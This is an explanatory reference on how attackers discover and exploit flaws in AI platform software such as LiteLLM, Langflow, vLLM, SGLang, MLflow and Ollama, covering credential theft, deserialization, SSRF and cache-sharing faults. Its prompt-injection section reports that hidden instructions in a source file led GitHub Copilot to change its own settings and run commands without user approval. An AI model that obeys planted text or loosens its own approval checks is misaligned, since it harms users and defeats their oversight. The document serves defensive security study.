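# How Attackers Search AI Platforms for Weaknesses

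## What an AI platform is made of and what attackers want from it

An AI platform is the software that runs AI models and connects them to users, data and tools, along with the services that host it. Most of it is ordinary code, such as web servers, databases, schedulers and file loaders, and it has ordinary flaws. An attacker who finds one of these flaws can take over a server without tricking the model. Pwn2Own, a long-running hacking contest, added a category for AI products in May 2025. In Trend Micro's *State of AI Security Report 1H 2025* (2025), the contest's organiser saw nothing specific to AI in the flaws that contestants used in that category, "except the targets themselves".

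Wiz, a Google-owned cloud security company, examined hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026), 90% of them ran self-hosted AI software, and 63% of organisations hosted their own models. Wiz calls these figures lower bounds and does not present them as a measure of worldwide adoption.

The CVE register gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, and a CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The KEV catalog, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains, lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. A flaw missing from the catalog may still have been exploited, since someone has to notice an attack before it can be listed. An exploit is a working method, usually a program, for using a flaw. A honeypot is a decoy server that researchers set up to record what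 attackers do to it. A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can send it input. An AI platform has many such points because it contains many separate programs that pass messages to one another.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company asks the firm's internal assistant to list last week's storm claims and draft a letter to each claimant. For every layer the request passes through, an attacker wants to know which inputs the layer acts on without checking and which secrets someone who controls the layer could reach.

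Everything runs on a hosting platform, which may be the company's own servers, a rented cloud account, or a specialist service that runs models for many customers on shared machines. The platform usually puts each program in a container, a walled-off environment that shares the host's operating system with its neighbours, and relies on that isolation for security. The platform's secrets are the broadest of any layer and include credentials for the cloud account itself and the passwords that administrators pass to programs at start-up as environment variables. In a report on three intrusions, Microsoft (2026) described attackers who got into Kestra, a tool that runs automated workflows. The compromised container had access to the control interface of Docker, the software that manages containers, and the attackers used that interface to read the environment variables of the other containers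 on the machine.

The clerk's question goes first to an agent builder, a tool such as Langflow or Flowise in which staff assemble a workflow from blocks that take the question, fetch records, call a model, run code and save the letters. Anyone who can edit a workflow can make the builder run code. When an outsider makes a server run code of the outsider's choosing, it is called remote code execution. Employees run their own code on an agent builder as part of normal use, so the defence rests largely on the login page, which many installations lack. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* lists Langflow, Flowise, the model server Ollama and the database ChromaDB among tools that ship without authentication. An agent also acts on the text it receives, so an outsider can sometimes trigger a tool by planting instructions in a message or document, a technique called prompt injection.

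To fetch the claims, the workflow calls an MCP server, which offers tools or data to a model through the Model Context Protocol. Under the protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), a server can expose resources, tools and prompts, and run either as a local process or as a remote service. The server trusts the program that calls it, and it needs its own login to the claims database. These logins tend to last a long time because, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), many outside services do not support the short-lived OAuth tokens that the protocol has supported since March 2025, so users give the server a permanent key instead. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) analysed more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers. Some 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on long-lived static ones, and only 8.5% used OAuth. These figures come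 from published code, so they show what the servers require but less about how companies set them up.

Once it has the claims, the workflow sends a prompt to the AI gateway, a proxy that passes requests to several model providers and holds the keys for all of them. LiteLLM, a widely deployed open-source gateway, brokers calls to more than 100 providers, according to The Hacker News (2026). Applications never see the provider keys. Instead, they use virtual keys that the gateway issues. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* explains that an administrator creates these with a master key. The gateway accepts a valid virtual key from anyone who presents it. It keeps its records in a PostgreSQL database. According to LiteLLM's *Self-Hosted Security & Encryption FAQ*, the software encrypts provider keys before storing them but leaves any cached prompts and answers in plain text, along with logs of requests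 and responses, which may now include the names of the clerk's claimants.

The gateway could forward the prompt to an outside provider, but here it sends it to a model that the company runs itself on an inference engine, the program that loads a model and computes its answers. *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (Majidi, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) compared five serving frameworks across open-source Python projects and found vLLM the most widely adopted. When several machines share the work, they communicate over links that are insecure by default, and vLLM's *Security* tells operators to put those machines on an isolated network. An API key protects only one family of web addresses on the server. Others, including some that generate text and one that pauses the engine, accept requests without a key from anyone who can connect. The engine can also fetch an image from a link in a prompt,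 which could allow server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider makes a server send requests to addresses the outsider picks. To reduce this risk, vLLM advises operators to list the domains the engine may contact. The engine holds few keys of its own, but it keeps every prompt it is working on in memory.

Before any of this, the engine loaded the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, from disk into the memory of a GPU, the chip that does the arithmetic. The engine trusts those files, and some older file formats can carry code that runs when the file is loaded. The company may not have picked the files deliberately. SiliconANGLE reports that 68% of the organisations hosting their own models got at least some of them inside third-party software, and 18% got all of them that way. The GPU also needs its own supporting software. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets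 containers use the GPU, operates across the boundary between container and host, and it was one of the products that contestants hacked at Pwn2Own.

### How requests share one GPU

A GPU costs too much to serve one clerk at a time, so the engine mixes requests. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving*, describe two phases. In prefill the engine processes all the tokens of a prompt (words or pieces of words) in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decode it produces one further token per step. Batching means running these steps for many requests together, and the engine rebuilds the batch at every step, so that requests join and leave as they start and finish. For each token it has processed, the engine also keeps intermediate results, so that it need not compute them again. They are sets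 of numbers called keys and values, and the store is the KV cache. (These keys have nothing to do with API keys.)

The cache is large, even for a fairly small model like Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. Each token needs 32 × 8 × 128 numbers for its key and as many for its value, which at two bytes per number takes 128 KiB. A prompt of 4,096 tokens takes 512 MiB. A GPU with 24 GB of memory has at most about 8 GB left after loading the weights, enough for 15 of these prompts. But prompts to the same assistant mostly begin with the same instructions and tool descriptions. If 90% of each prompt is a common opening that the engine stores once, each further request adds only about 51 MiB, and 139 requests fit. Anwar and Keshvadi calculated these figures as upper bounds and did not measure them, but the gap between 15 and 139 is wide enough to explain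 why operators want to share the cache between requests.

Engines find shared prompt openings by comparing tokens. vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and reuses a block when a hash of its tokens and all the tokens before them matches one it has stored. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced vLLM and its block design. SGLang, another engine, keeps a tree of past token sequences and can match an opening of any length.

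Sharing a cache between users is safe only if every stored entry equals the value the engine would get by recomputing the same tokens without a cache. *Vosti* (2026), a project to prove mathematically that an inference engine is correct, makes this the central rule for its cache. If an engine breaks the rule, one user's answer can depend on another user's prompt. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the engine as a security boundary. The engine's code determines which requests share cached state and which customers share a batch.

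### What attackers take

A provider key is the most portable thing an attacker can steal from an AI platform, because it works from anywhere. It is a string of characters that an application sends to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider, which then bills the key's owner. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* quotes researchers at the security firm Check Point, who say that the credentials in a gateway give "direct, billable access to AI providers with no further authentication required". Using or reselling someone else's access to a model at their expense is called LLMjacking.

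Computing time is an older target for attackers. In two of the three intrusions that Microsoft described, the attackers installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. They don't appear to have been after the GPUs, because they tuned the machines for RandomX, a calculation designed for ordinary processors, so a badly guarded server with no AI on it would have served them about as well.

Cloud credentials give an attacker access to the rest of a company's account, including its storage, its databases and the ability to rent more machines. The malware that attackers put into a release of LiteLLM in October 2026 is a fair example of what they try to steal. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malware collected credentials for Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also searched for the login files of the AI coding tools Codex,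 Claude, Gemini and Cursor, and tried to extract stored credentials from gateway databases.

Attackers also want data. Prompts contain whatever employees paste into them, and retrieval systems need access to the documents they feed to a model. Microsoft mentions no copying of models in any of its three cases, probably because many of the models that companies host, such as Llama-3.1-8B, are free to download. Model weights become worth stealing when a company has trained the model itself or tuned it on private records.

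Some attackers mainly want a foothold, a lasting way back in from which they can reach other machines. The October release of LiteLLM shows how much an attacker can do with one. According to the company's account, summarised by Help Net Security, an intruder probably got into its internal gateway, which was open to the internet, and took engineers' GitHub tokens from the plain-text logs. The intruder then used those tokens to publish the poisoned version.

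### Why a gateway is worth more than an application

At the insurance company, an attacker who takes over the clerk's assistant gets one virtual key, perhaps with a spending limit, and access to whatever that workflow could reach. An attacker who takes over the gateway gets every provider key in it, the secrets that decrypt the stored credentials, and all the prompts and responses that pass through, according to The Hacker News. Wiz calls this "credential concentration" and adds that a LiteLLM proxy may also have cloud permissions and connections to internal MCP servers.

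Encrypting the stored provider keys protects them from a thief who has only a copy of the database, but does little against one who runs code inside the gateway. The gateway needs a usable key each time it forwards a request, so the running program must be able to decrypt it. LiteLLM does this with a "salt key", which the administrator sets as an environment variable. If there is no salt key, it uses the master key instead, so the same key gives administrative access to the gateway and decrypts its stored credentials. The attackers in Microsoft's LiteLLM case ran code inside the gateway. They read its environment variables, took the database login from them, and copied the tables of model settings and virtual keys.

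A gateway is still worth having. Without one, provider keys end up in every application and on developers' laptops, and each copy can leak. A virtual key with a spending limit does little damage if it leaks and is easy to cancel. The company is swapping many small risks for one big one, which seems sensible only if it guards the gateway as it would a password vault. Microsoft recommends roughly that, and warns against exposing management interfaces directly to the internet.

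### Chance or intent

An attacker who breaks into an AI server may or may not have been looking for AI systems. In opportunistic discovery, someone finds or uses a flaw by chance, by generic scanning, or by trying a known exploit on any system that responds. In adversarial discovery, attackers choose AI systems as targets and study them to find or adapt flaws. The claim that adversaries now hunt for AI flaws refers to adversarial discovery, and a break-in alone can't prove or disprove it.

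Four observable signs point towards adversarial discovery. They are this reference's own test, not an industry standard, and each can mislead on its own.

- The attacker chose the target because it runs AI. The company GreyNoise, which monitors scanning across the internet, recorded two addresses that probed more than 73 model endpoints from 28 December 2025, in 80,469 sessions over eleven days, looking for misconfigured proxies that might leak access to commercial models. That is hard to read as chance. But choosing AI does not make someone a criminal: GreyNoise judged a separate campaign, from 62 addresses, to be probably the work of researchers or bug hunters.

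- The attacker knows the product's internals. Wiz watched intruders on its LiteLLM honeypots read the master key out of the running program's memory, where one has to know which variable to ask for. Wiz adds a caveat that applies widely: the knowledge may belong to whoever wrote the tool, and the person running it may have none.

- The attacker finds a flaw, or adapts one, before common tools do. Once a public scanner includes a check for a flaw, anyone can use it without understanding it. Use before that point means that somebody did the work. Wiz says that attackers often turn flaws in open-source AI software into weapons as soon as the fix appears in the code, ahead of any CVE number. This sign bears most directly on the claim, and it is also the hardest to observe, because defenders have to recognise an attack that has no name yet.

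- The loot is specific to AI. In the second of Microsoft's three cases, attackers altered RAGFlow, a document-retrieval system, so that it sent them each model-provider key that a user entered. They installed no miner. Loot shows what an attacker wanted, though, and says little about how the attacker got in. A thief can use a borrowed exploit and still go straight for the provider keys.

### History: 2021 to mid-2025

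In the early years, researchers found most of the weaknesses. TensorFlow, Google's open-source library for building and running models, received around two hundred CVE entries in 2021. Many came from Google's own testing and from security teams at the Chinese companies Qihoo 360 and Baidu, who fed malformed inputs to the library's numerical operations until something crashed or read the wrong memory. No comparable wave of attacks followed these audits, so there was no attacker to show any of the four signs.

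Ray, an open-source framework for spreading machine-learning work over many computers, accepted jobs without a login from anyone who could reach its control interface. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, regarded this as a design choice because operators were supposed to keep Ray inside a trusted network, but many did not. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been using exposed Ray clusters since September 2023 to mine cryptocurrency and had gained access to credentials, including tokens for AI services. Attackers needed little study to get in, because the missing login was public knowledge.

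Selling stolen model access became a business at about the same time, and it did not require breaking AI software. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people, accusing them of using customers' keys to its Azure OpenAI service and reselling the access. The keys had been scraped from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*.

Skilled people were studying AI products by May 2025, when they competed for prize money at the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin. Trend Micro counted 28 previously unknown flaws over the three days, seven of them in the AI category. Competitors successfully attacked AI products including the vector database Chroma and NVIDIA's Triton inference server. Nobody attempted Ollama, although it was on the list. When the organisers asked, competitors said they had exploits for it but had held them back because Ollama updates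 so often that it made a poor target for a high-stakes contest. Trend Micro points out that criminals do not work under that constraint.

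## How the published flaws work

A patch is good evidence of what a program's developers had assumed, because the new code usually checks something that the old code did not. In 2026 the developers of LiteLLM, Langflow, MLflow and Ollama patched serious flaws, and in most cases the failed assumption is easy to state. SGLang is the exception, because several of its flaws became public before any patch existed.

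### Authentication that fails open

LiteLLM can pass requests to a company's MCP servers as well as to model providers. Most callers present a LiteLLM key, which it can check itself. But some MCP servers use OAuth, and their callers present a token that LiteLLM cannot check and must forward to the server. Both arrive in the same request field, so LiteLLM has to determine which kind of credential it has received.

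Before version 1.84.0, LiteLLM first checked whether a credential was a valid LiteLLM key. If the check failed, it treated the credential as an OAuth token and let the request continue under an empty identity. The code never checked whether the MCP server used OAuth, as the code-security company Corgea explains in its analysis of the flaw, CVE-2026-59822. An outsider could therefore get a request through with any made-up token. Security engineers say that a check like this "fails open", whereas one that "fails closed" refuses whatever it cannot verify.

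At the insurance company, an outsider who could reach the gateway could have called the claims lookup tool without a key. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), an attacker could list and call the configured tools and reach the services behind them. The flaw does not let anyone run code on the gateway itself, but some companies connect tools that change source code or administer cloud accounts, and for them this limit may not matter much.

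The fix narrows the exception for OAuth. LiteLLM now works out which MCP servers a request is for and passes an unrecognised token along only if all of them use OAuth. If it cannot identify a server, it refuses the request. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12773* describes a closely related flaw in the same login code, fixed earlier in version 1.81.16, that let callers with rejected keys reach MCP servers set to accept every key.

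### Features that run what they are given

Connecting to an MCP server that runs as a local program means starting that program. LiteLLM has a preview that lets administrators test a server before saving it. The preview took a complete configuration from the request, including the name of the program to start, and started that program on the gateway's machine. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), LiteLLM required only a valid key and did not check the key holder's role.

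The developers had in effect assumed that anyone with a key could be trusted to install software. But a gateway exists largely to give keys to people and programs that nobody would trust that far, such as the clerk's assistant. Anyone who got hold of the assistant's key could have run commands with the gateway's privileges and then read the provider keys. LiteLLM could not remove the risky step, because the preview has to start the software to test it. Version 1.83.7 instead tightened the rules on who may use the feature.

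An attacker still needed a key until researchers found a way round the login through a flaw in Starlette, a separate toolkit for building web services in Python. LiteLLM and vLLM both run on FastAPI, a popular framework built on Starlette. The German security firm X41 D-Sec found the flaw, CVE-2026-48710 or "BadHost", during an audit of vLLM organised by the non-profit OSTIF.

A web request contains the path of the requested page and, separately, the name of the host the sender wants to reach. Starlette joined the two into a full address and then split that address into parts again. OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026) explains that Starlette did not check whether the host name was valid. A sender could put characters in it that mark where one part of an address ends and the next begins, which made Starlette split the address in the wrong place and produce the wrong path. The router, which decides which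 code to run, used the original path, but many applications based their access checks on the rebuilt one. A request for an administrative function could therefore pass the check as a request for a public page.

LiteLLM's login check was one of those that read the rebuilt path, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026). In June 2026, the security company Horizon3.ai confirmed in *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* that an outsider could combine the two flaws to run commands on a gateway without a key. The severity score rose only from 9.9 to 10.0, which understates the change, because an attacker who had previously needed a key now needed only a connection to the gateway.

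Starlette and LiteLLM have each released a fix. Starlette 1.0.1 checks the host name and, if it is malformed, uses the server's own address instead, according to *CVE-2026-48710 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database. LiteLLM corrected its own check in version 1.84.0. A reverse proxy, a server that stands in front of an application and forwards requests to it, also blocks the attack if it rejects malformed host names. GitLab concludes that most LiteLLM deployments were safe for this reason, but SecWest's *BadHost* notes that research and development servers often have no such proxy.

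The people involved disagreed about whose flaw it was. In Trylesinski's *CVE-2026-48710*, Starlette's maintainer blames the applications. He argues that the router always ran the right code, and that comparing paths is a fragile way to decide access anyway, because a trailing slash or a capital letter can also defeat the comparison. SecWest objects that Starlette's own severity score of 6.5 understated the danger to the services built on it. Both seem right about their own layer. In the library, the flaw is a mismatch between two strings, and it becomes dangerous only when an application relies on the wrong one, as many did. OSTIF calls this a "responsibility gap": if Starlette had left the flaw alone, thousands of projects would have had to fix it separately.

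X41 found the flaw on 27 January 2026 and reported it on 4 February. The patched version came out on 21 May, almost four months after the discovery. Trylesinski defended the delay by saying that the maintainers have full-time jobs and work on Starlette unpaid. Even after the patch, some operators could not simply upgrade. Corgea found that certain LiteLLM releases required a version of FastAPI that installed the vulnerable Starlette.

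### User content treated as code

Langflow lets the owner of a workflow publish it, for instance as a chatbot that anyone with the link can use. Visitors do not log in, so the part of Langflow that prepares a public workflow has to accept requests from strangers. The developers assumed that strangers would only run the workflow that the owner had published.

But the same function also let the caller supply a complete workflow definition, which Langflow then used in place of the stored one. Workflow definitions contain Python code, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) notes that the server ran this code without a sandbox to restrict what it could do. An outsider could therefore run any code on the server. The researcher who found the flaw says in a write-up on HackerNoon that an attacker needed only the identifier of a public workflow, which shared chatbot links often reveal. On a server with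 Langflow's default automatic login, the attacker did not need an existing workflow, because they could create a public one themselves. The attack worked all six times the researcher tried it on the then-current version.

Langflow had already repaired a flaw that had the same result. In April 2025, *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) described CVE-2025-3248, which affected the feature that checks a user's custom code for errors. SonicWall explains that Langflow wanted to flag mistakes while the user was still typing, so it let anyone use the feature without logging in. Python runs parts of a function's definition as it reads it in, so checking the code also ran some of it. Langflow's developers fixed the flaw by requiring a login.

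They could not do the same for public workflows, which are meant to be used without logging in. The proper fix was to stop accepting workflow definitions from the public, a point that Briefly's *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* repeats from other coverage of the flaw. The developers' first patch had closed one route to the dangerous step but left the step in place, so another researcher could reach it by a different route.

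Automated tools are not much help here, because Langflow is designed to run users' code. Levin (2026), in *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow*, calls Langflow "a nightmare of false positives" for a standard scanner. A scanner can find every place where the program executes code, but deciding which of those places should be off limits to unauthenticated users takes some understanding of the product.

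### Unsafe deserialization

Programs keep their data in memory as linked objects. To save an object or send it elsewhere, a program converts it to bytes, which is called serialization. Converting the bytes back into an object is called deserialization. Python's built-in format for this is pickle. A pickle is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object. Those instructions can call other functions, so whoever writes a pickle can choose code to run on the machine that loads it.

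*We R in a right pickle with all these insecure serialization formats* (Schulz and Bonner, 2024) traces public demonstrations of this back to a 2011 talk by Marco Slaviero. Machine-learning developers nonetheless adopted pickle for saving trained models because it handles almost any object without extra work. In *Never a dill moment* (2021), Trail of Bits warned about this and released Fickling, a tool that takes a pickle apart without running it.

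Inference engines have used pickle to send data over networks. An engine that spreads a model over several GPUs has to pass objects between processes, sometimes on different machines. In 2024 the security firm Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models, received these objects through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and unpickled whatever arrived. The code relied on only the engine's own processes sending messages, so an outsider who could reach the connection could run code on the server. Meta fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, by replacing pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data.

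Over the following year, Oligo found the same mistake in engines from NVIDIA and Microsoft and in vLLM, SGLang and Modular's server. Lumelsky (2025), the company's researcher, named the pattern ShadowMQ. Developers had copied files from one project to another, in some cases line for line, and nobody seems to have checked whether the network around the copied code was still closed. The Hacker News (2025) gives two very different severity ratings for the original flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. The right rating for a given server depends a good deal on who can connect to it.

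The projects responded to the flaw in different ways. NVIDIA changed TensorRT-LLM to sign its internal messages with a secret shared by its processes, so that a receiver can reject an outsider's message before unpickling it. vLLM made a newer engine design the default and left the old one unrepaired. Meta's approach looks the safest, since it works even if an attacker reaches the connection, whereas signing protects the server only as long as no attacker learns the secret.

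In March 2026 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published three flaws in SGLang that Orca Security had found. Two let an outsider run code, one through the part of SGLang that generates images and other media, and the other through the part that spreads the processing of inputs over several machines. According to CERT/CC, these attacks work only if the operator has switched on the feature concerned and the attacker knows the network port and can reach it. The third flaw was in a script for replaying crash records, which unpickled the records without checking them.

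CERT/CC then published two more notices, *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) in May and *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) in July. Both reported that no patch existed and that the maintainers had not replied. The July flaw, CVE-2026-14890, was in a backup feature for models that divide their work among specialised sub-networks. The feature listened on an address that other machines could reach, and CERT/CC found no login and no safeguard on what it unpickled. Without a patch, operators can only switch the feature off or block outsiders from reaching the port.

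SGLang had a safer loader that refused a list of dangerous functions, but CERT/CC later reported that the list was incomplete, so an attacker could choose a function that was not on it (CVE-2026-15969). A list of permitted functions would have been more robust, because any function left off it would stay blocked. Another flaw in the batch, CVE-2026-15976, involved model files from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. CERT/CC traced it to a fallback to the unsafe way of loading pickled files. LiteLLM's handling of failed logins had the same kind of flaw, with a token instead of a file.

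Two of SGLang's flaws in that batch did not involve pickle. If the operator had set only an administrator's key, a status page returned API keys to anyone who requested it (CVE-2026-15977). The sensible stopgap is to block outside access to that page until a corrected version is installed. If the operator had set no keys, an outsider could make the engine send out a copy of the model's weights (CVE-2026-15978). Operators can avoid this by setting a key.

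### Server-side request forgery

MLflow is an open-source platform for tracking machine-learning experiments and managing models. It can notify another service of changes by sending a message to a web address the user registers, called a webhook. A test function sends a trial message and shows the reply. On a default server, anyone who could connect could use the test function without logging in.

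The danger is that the server can reach machines inside the company's network that an outsider cannot. On a rented cloud machine, it can usually also reach the metadata service, an internal address that issues temporary credentials for the cloud account. MLflow's developers knew about the risk. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-39649* (2026) describes an earlier flaw, CVE-2026-2393, which let a logged-in user register any address and was fixed in version 3.9.0. Version 3.10.0 then added a guard that looked up each address and rejected those that were not public, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-64849*.

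The guard checked only the address the user typed. Web servers can answer a request with a redirect, an instruction to go to another address, and MLflow followed redirects without checking them. An attacker could register an ordinary public address that redirected MLflow to the metadata service, and the test function would then display the answer. OSV's *CVE-2026-64849* notes that MLflow also looked up the host name again when it sent the message, so an attacker who controlled the name could point it to a harmless address for the check and an internal one a moment later. In the Starlette flaw, too, the software checked one value and acted on another. A sound fix has to connect to the exact address that passed the check and examine every redirect in the same way. MLflow fixed the flaw in version 3.15.0. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that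 attackers have used it to steal cloud credentials.

Ollama's model download carries a similar risk without any mistake in the code. A model's name can include the address of the registry, or online store, that holds it, so anyone who can ask an Ollama server to download a model can choose where the server connects. The campaign that GreyNoise traced to 62 IP addresses probed this feature. Choosing the registry is convenient for someone running Ollama on a laptop, but if the server is open to the internet, strangers can choose it too, so the operator has to limit outgoing connections with a firewall.

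### Memory disclosure

Ollama reads models from GGUF files, which begin with a description of their contents, including the position and size of each tensor (an array of the model's weights). Ollama can also quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits per number so that it takes up less memory. Before version 0.17.1, Ollama read the number of bytes given in the description without checking that the file was that long.

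An attacker could upload a file that declared a tensor larger than the data it contained. Ollama read past the end of the data into the memory next to it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-7482*, this could include API keys, environment variables, system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) and other users' conversations. Ollama then wrote all of it into the new model as if it were weights. The attacker could collect it by telling the server to upload the finished model to the attacker's own registry, which is another case of the caller choosing where the server connects.

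Ollama is written largely in Go, a language that normally stops a program from reading outside its own data. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-36799* (2026) explains that the file-reading code used a Go package that bypasses this protection. Programmers do this for speed but must then check the bounds themselves, and Ollama's programmers had not done so.

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the flaw would have mattered little if everyone had kept that setting. However, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) notes that operators widely use a documented setting that opens it to the network. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* confirms that neither uploading the file nor exporting the model requires a login. The fix is to compare the declared sizes with the file's real length before reading anything. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, also came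 from trusting a declared length and also leaked nearby memory.

### Missing checks between users

A company may give hundreds of employees or customers accounts on one Langflow server, each with their own workflows. A request to run a workflow includes the workflow's identifier. Until April 2026, Langflow ran the requested workflow if the user was logged in, without checking whether it belonged to them.

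MITRE's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) gives the flaw an initial score of 9.9, even though an attacker needed an account and the identifier of someone else's workflow. A workflow runs with its owner's connections, so an attacker who runs it may see the data it fetches and will use up the owner's model budget.

According to Corgea, the fix makes Langflow check that the person making a request owns the workflow, whether the request gives the workflow's identifier or its name. If the person does not own it, Langflow reports that the workflow does not exist, because a refusal would confirm to an attacker that a guessed identifier was real.

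### Prompt injection that reaches a tool

In all the cases so far, a program mishandled something the attacker sent it. Prompt injection works through the model instead. It leads to code execution if other software runs the model's output, or if the model can use a tool that runs commands.

An early example was in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. One of its components answered maths questions by prompting the model to write a short Python program, then running it. A user could request a program that did something other than maths, and the component would run it (CVE-2023-29374). The developers replaced Python with a calculator that evaluates only numerical expressions. vLLM had a subtler flaw (CVE-2025-9141) in its code for reading tool calls written by the model Qwen3-Coder. If a call contained a value of an unknown type, vLLM evaluated the value as Python.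 A user who got the model to put code there could run it on the inference server. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.10.1.1.

These two have complete fixes because neither component needed to execute what the model wrote. Coding assistants are harder to fix because they need to run commands. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger described a flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773. Instructions hidden in a source file could lead the assistant to change its own settings so that it could run any command without asking the user for approval. Microsoft patched it the same month. Rehberger argued that an assistant should not be able to edit such settings without a person's approval.

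SQL injection shows why prompt injection is hard to fix. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and in an SQL injection an attacker's input becomes part of the query. runZero's *Latest LiteLLM vulnerabilities* reports a 2026 case in the code LiteLLM uses to verify keys (CVE-2026-42208). The developers applied the standard fix, which is to send the query and the caller's value to the database separately so that the value cannot run as an instruction. Language models have no equivalent separation. They receive the operator's instructions and a stranger's document as one stream of tokens, and training only makes them more likely to follow the right instructions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre drew this comparison in December 2025 and concluded that prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

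So developers limit the damage an injected instruction can do. The insurance company's assistant could read storm claims under a login that only allows reading claims, and it could draft letters without being able to send them. An injected instruction might still spoil a draft, but the assistant would have no tool for running code.

### How much of this is specific to AI

Almost none of the flaws in this list are specific to AI, which is one objection to treating AI platforms as a special target. The public records support this objection. All of the main flaws above fit under headings in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of general software mistakes, and those headings would apply equally well to a payroll system. The types below follow the entries at NVD, GitLab, INCIBE (Spain's cybersecurity institute) and MITRE. The type for MLflow is CWE's own heading for request forgery.

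| Flaw | Weakness type | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59822 | Improper authentication | 1.84.0 |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | Command injection | 1.83.7 |
| Starlette, CVE-2026-48710 | Inconsistent interpretation of web requests | 1.0.1 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection; missing authentication | 1.9.0 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-14890 | Deserialization of untrusted data | No patch at publication |
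| MLflow, CVE-2026-64849 | Server-side request forgery | 3.15.0 |
| Ollama, CVE-2026-7482 | Out-of-bounds read | 0.17.1 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-55255 | Authorisation bypass through a user-controlled key | 1.9.1 |

One way to test whether a flaw depends on the model is to imagine the same software without the model. A gateway to ordinary databases could also let failed logins through, and an image editor could also trust the size that a file declares. Prompt injection depends on the model, because otherwise nothing would read the planted text and act on it. Some flaws in how an engine shares its cache or batches between users may also depend on the model, though they appear only when several requests arrive together.

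Security vendors sometimes overstate how new these flaws are. PointGuard AI's *ShadowMQ* calls the copied pickle code "a new class of AI-specific supply-chain vulnerabilities", but the mechanism was public in 2011, and programmers copied insecure code from one another long before inference engines existed. What was new in 2025 was how many widely used engines had the same mistake at once, and that had more to do with a young, hurried industry than with the technology.

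Still, the objection is weaker than it seems. AI platforms combine features that other software usually keeps apart. Langflow serves web pages to strangers and also runs Python, and LiteLLM stores keys and also starts programs. Old mistakes do more damage in software like that. We also can't infer from a flaw's type how people find it. A generic scanner can try a list of common passwords on any server, but it is unlikely to discover that LiteLLM treats a rejected key as someone else's OAuth token, or that Langflow's public page accepts a replacement workflow. Researchers had to learn how the products work to find the flaws described here, and an attacker with ordinary web skills and the same source code could have done the same.

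## What laboratory tests of serving software found

A single request or file can trigger most of the flaws described so far. Other flaws appear only when several users' requests overlap, and researchers look for these by running experiments on engines they have installed themselves. These experiments can show that a flaw exists and that an ordinary user can trigger it with valid requests, but they can't show that attackers use it.

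### Testing with overlapping requests

Fuzzing means feeding a program many altered inputs and watching for signs of trouble. A conventional fuzzer changes bytes in a file until the program that reads it crashes, much as the auditors of TensorFlow did in 2021. This works less well on an inference engine, because a valid request can still do damage when the engine processes it alongside another, and the damage isn't always a crash. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied five engines in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* and found that more than 35% of the bugs had other symptoms.

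Zhao and colleagues built a fuzzer called GRIEF for this problem. Its input is a timed trace, a script of what several clients do and when. A client can send a request, cancel it, disconnect or wait. GRIEF alters traces by shifting the times, by adding, removing or changing events, or by splicing pieces of different traces together. Some splices combine the part of one trace that fills the cache with the part of another that puts the server under load, because an engine is most likely to reuse or discard the wrong cache entry under those conditions. GRIEF monitors response times, memory use and cache activity, and keeps the traces that produced unusual behavior as starting points for new ones.

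Each request also belongs to a "prompt family", a group of requests with identical text. If a family gets different answers in a quiet trace and a crowded one, the wording can't have caused the difference.

### Telling a fault from ordinary variation

GRIEF's lightest check runs after every trace and examines the server from the outside. It flags requests that time out, long stalls, garbled answers and cache memory that the engine never releases. A flag indicates only a possible fault, because heavy load alone sometimes slows a server.

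Another check examines the engine's internal stream of events about its cache blocks. It can catch, for example, a block that the engine computed under one adapter and reused under another. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that tunes a shared model for one customer or task. GRIEF reports such an anomaly only if it recurs in at least two thirds of the reruns.

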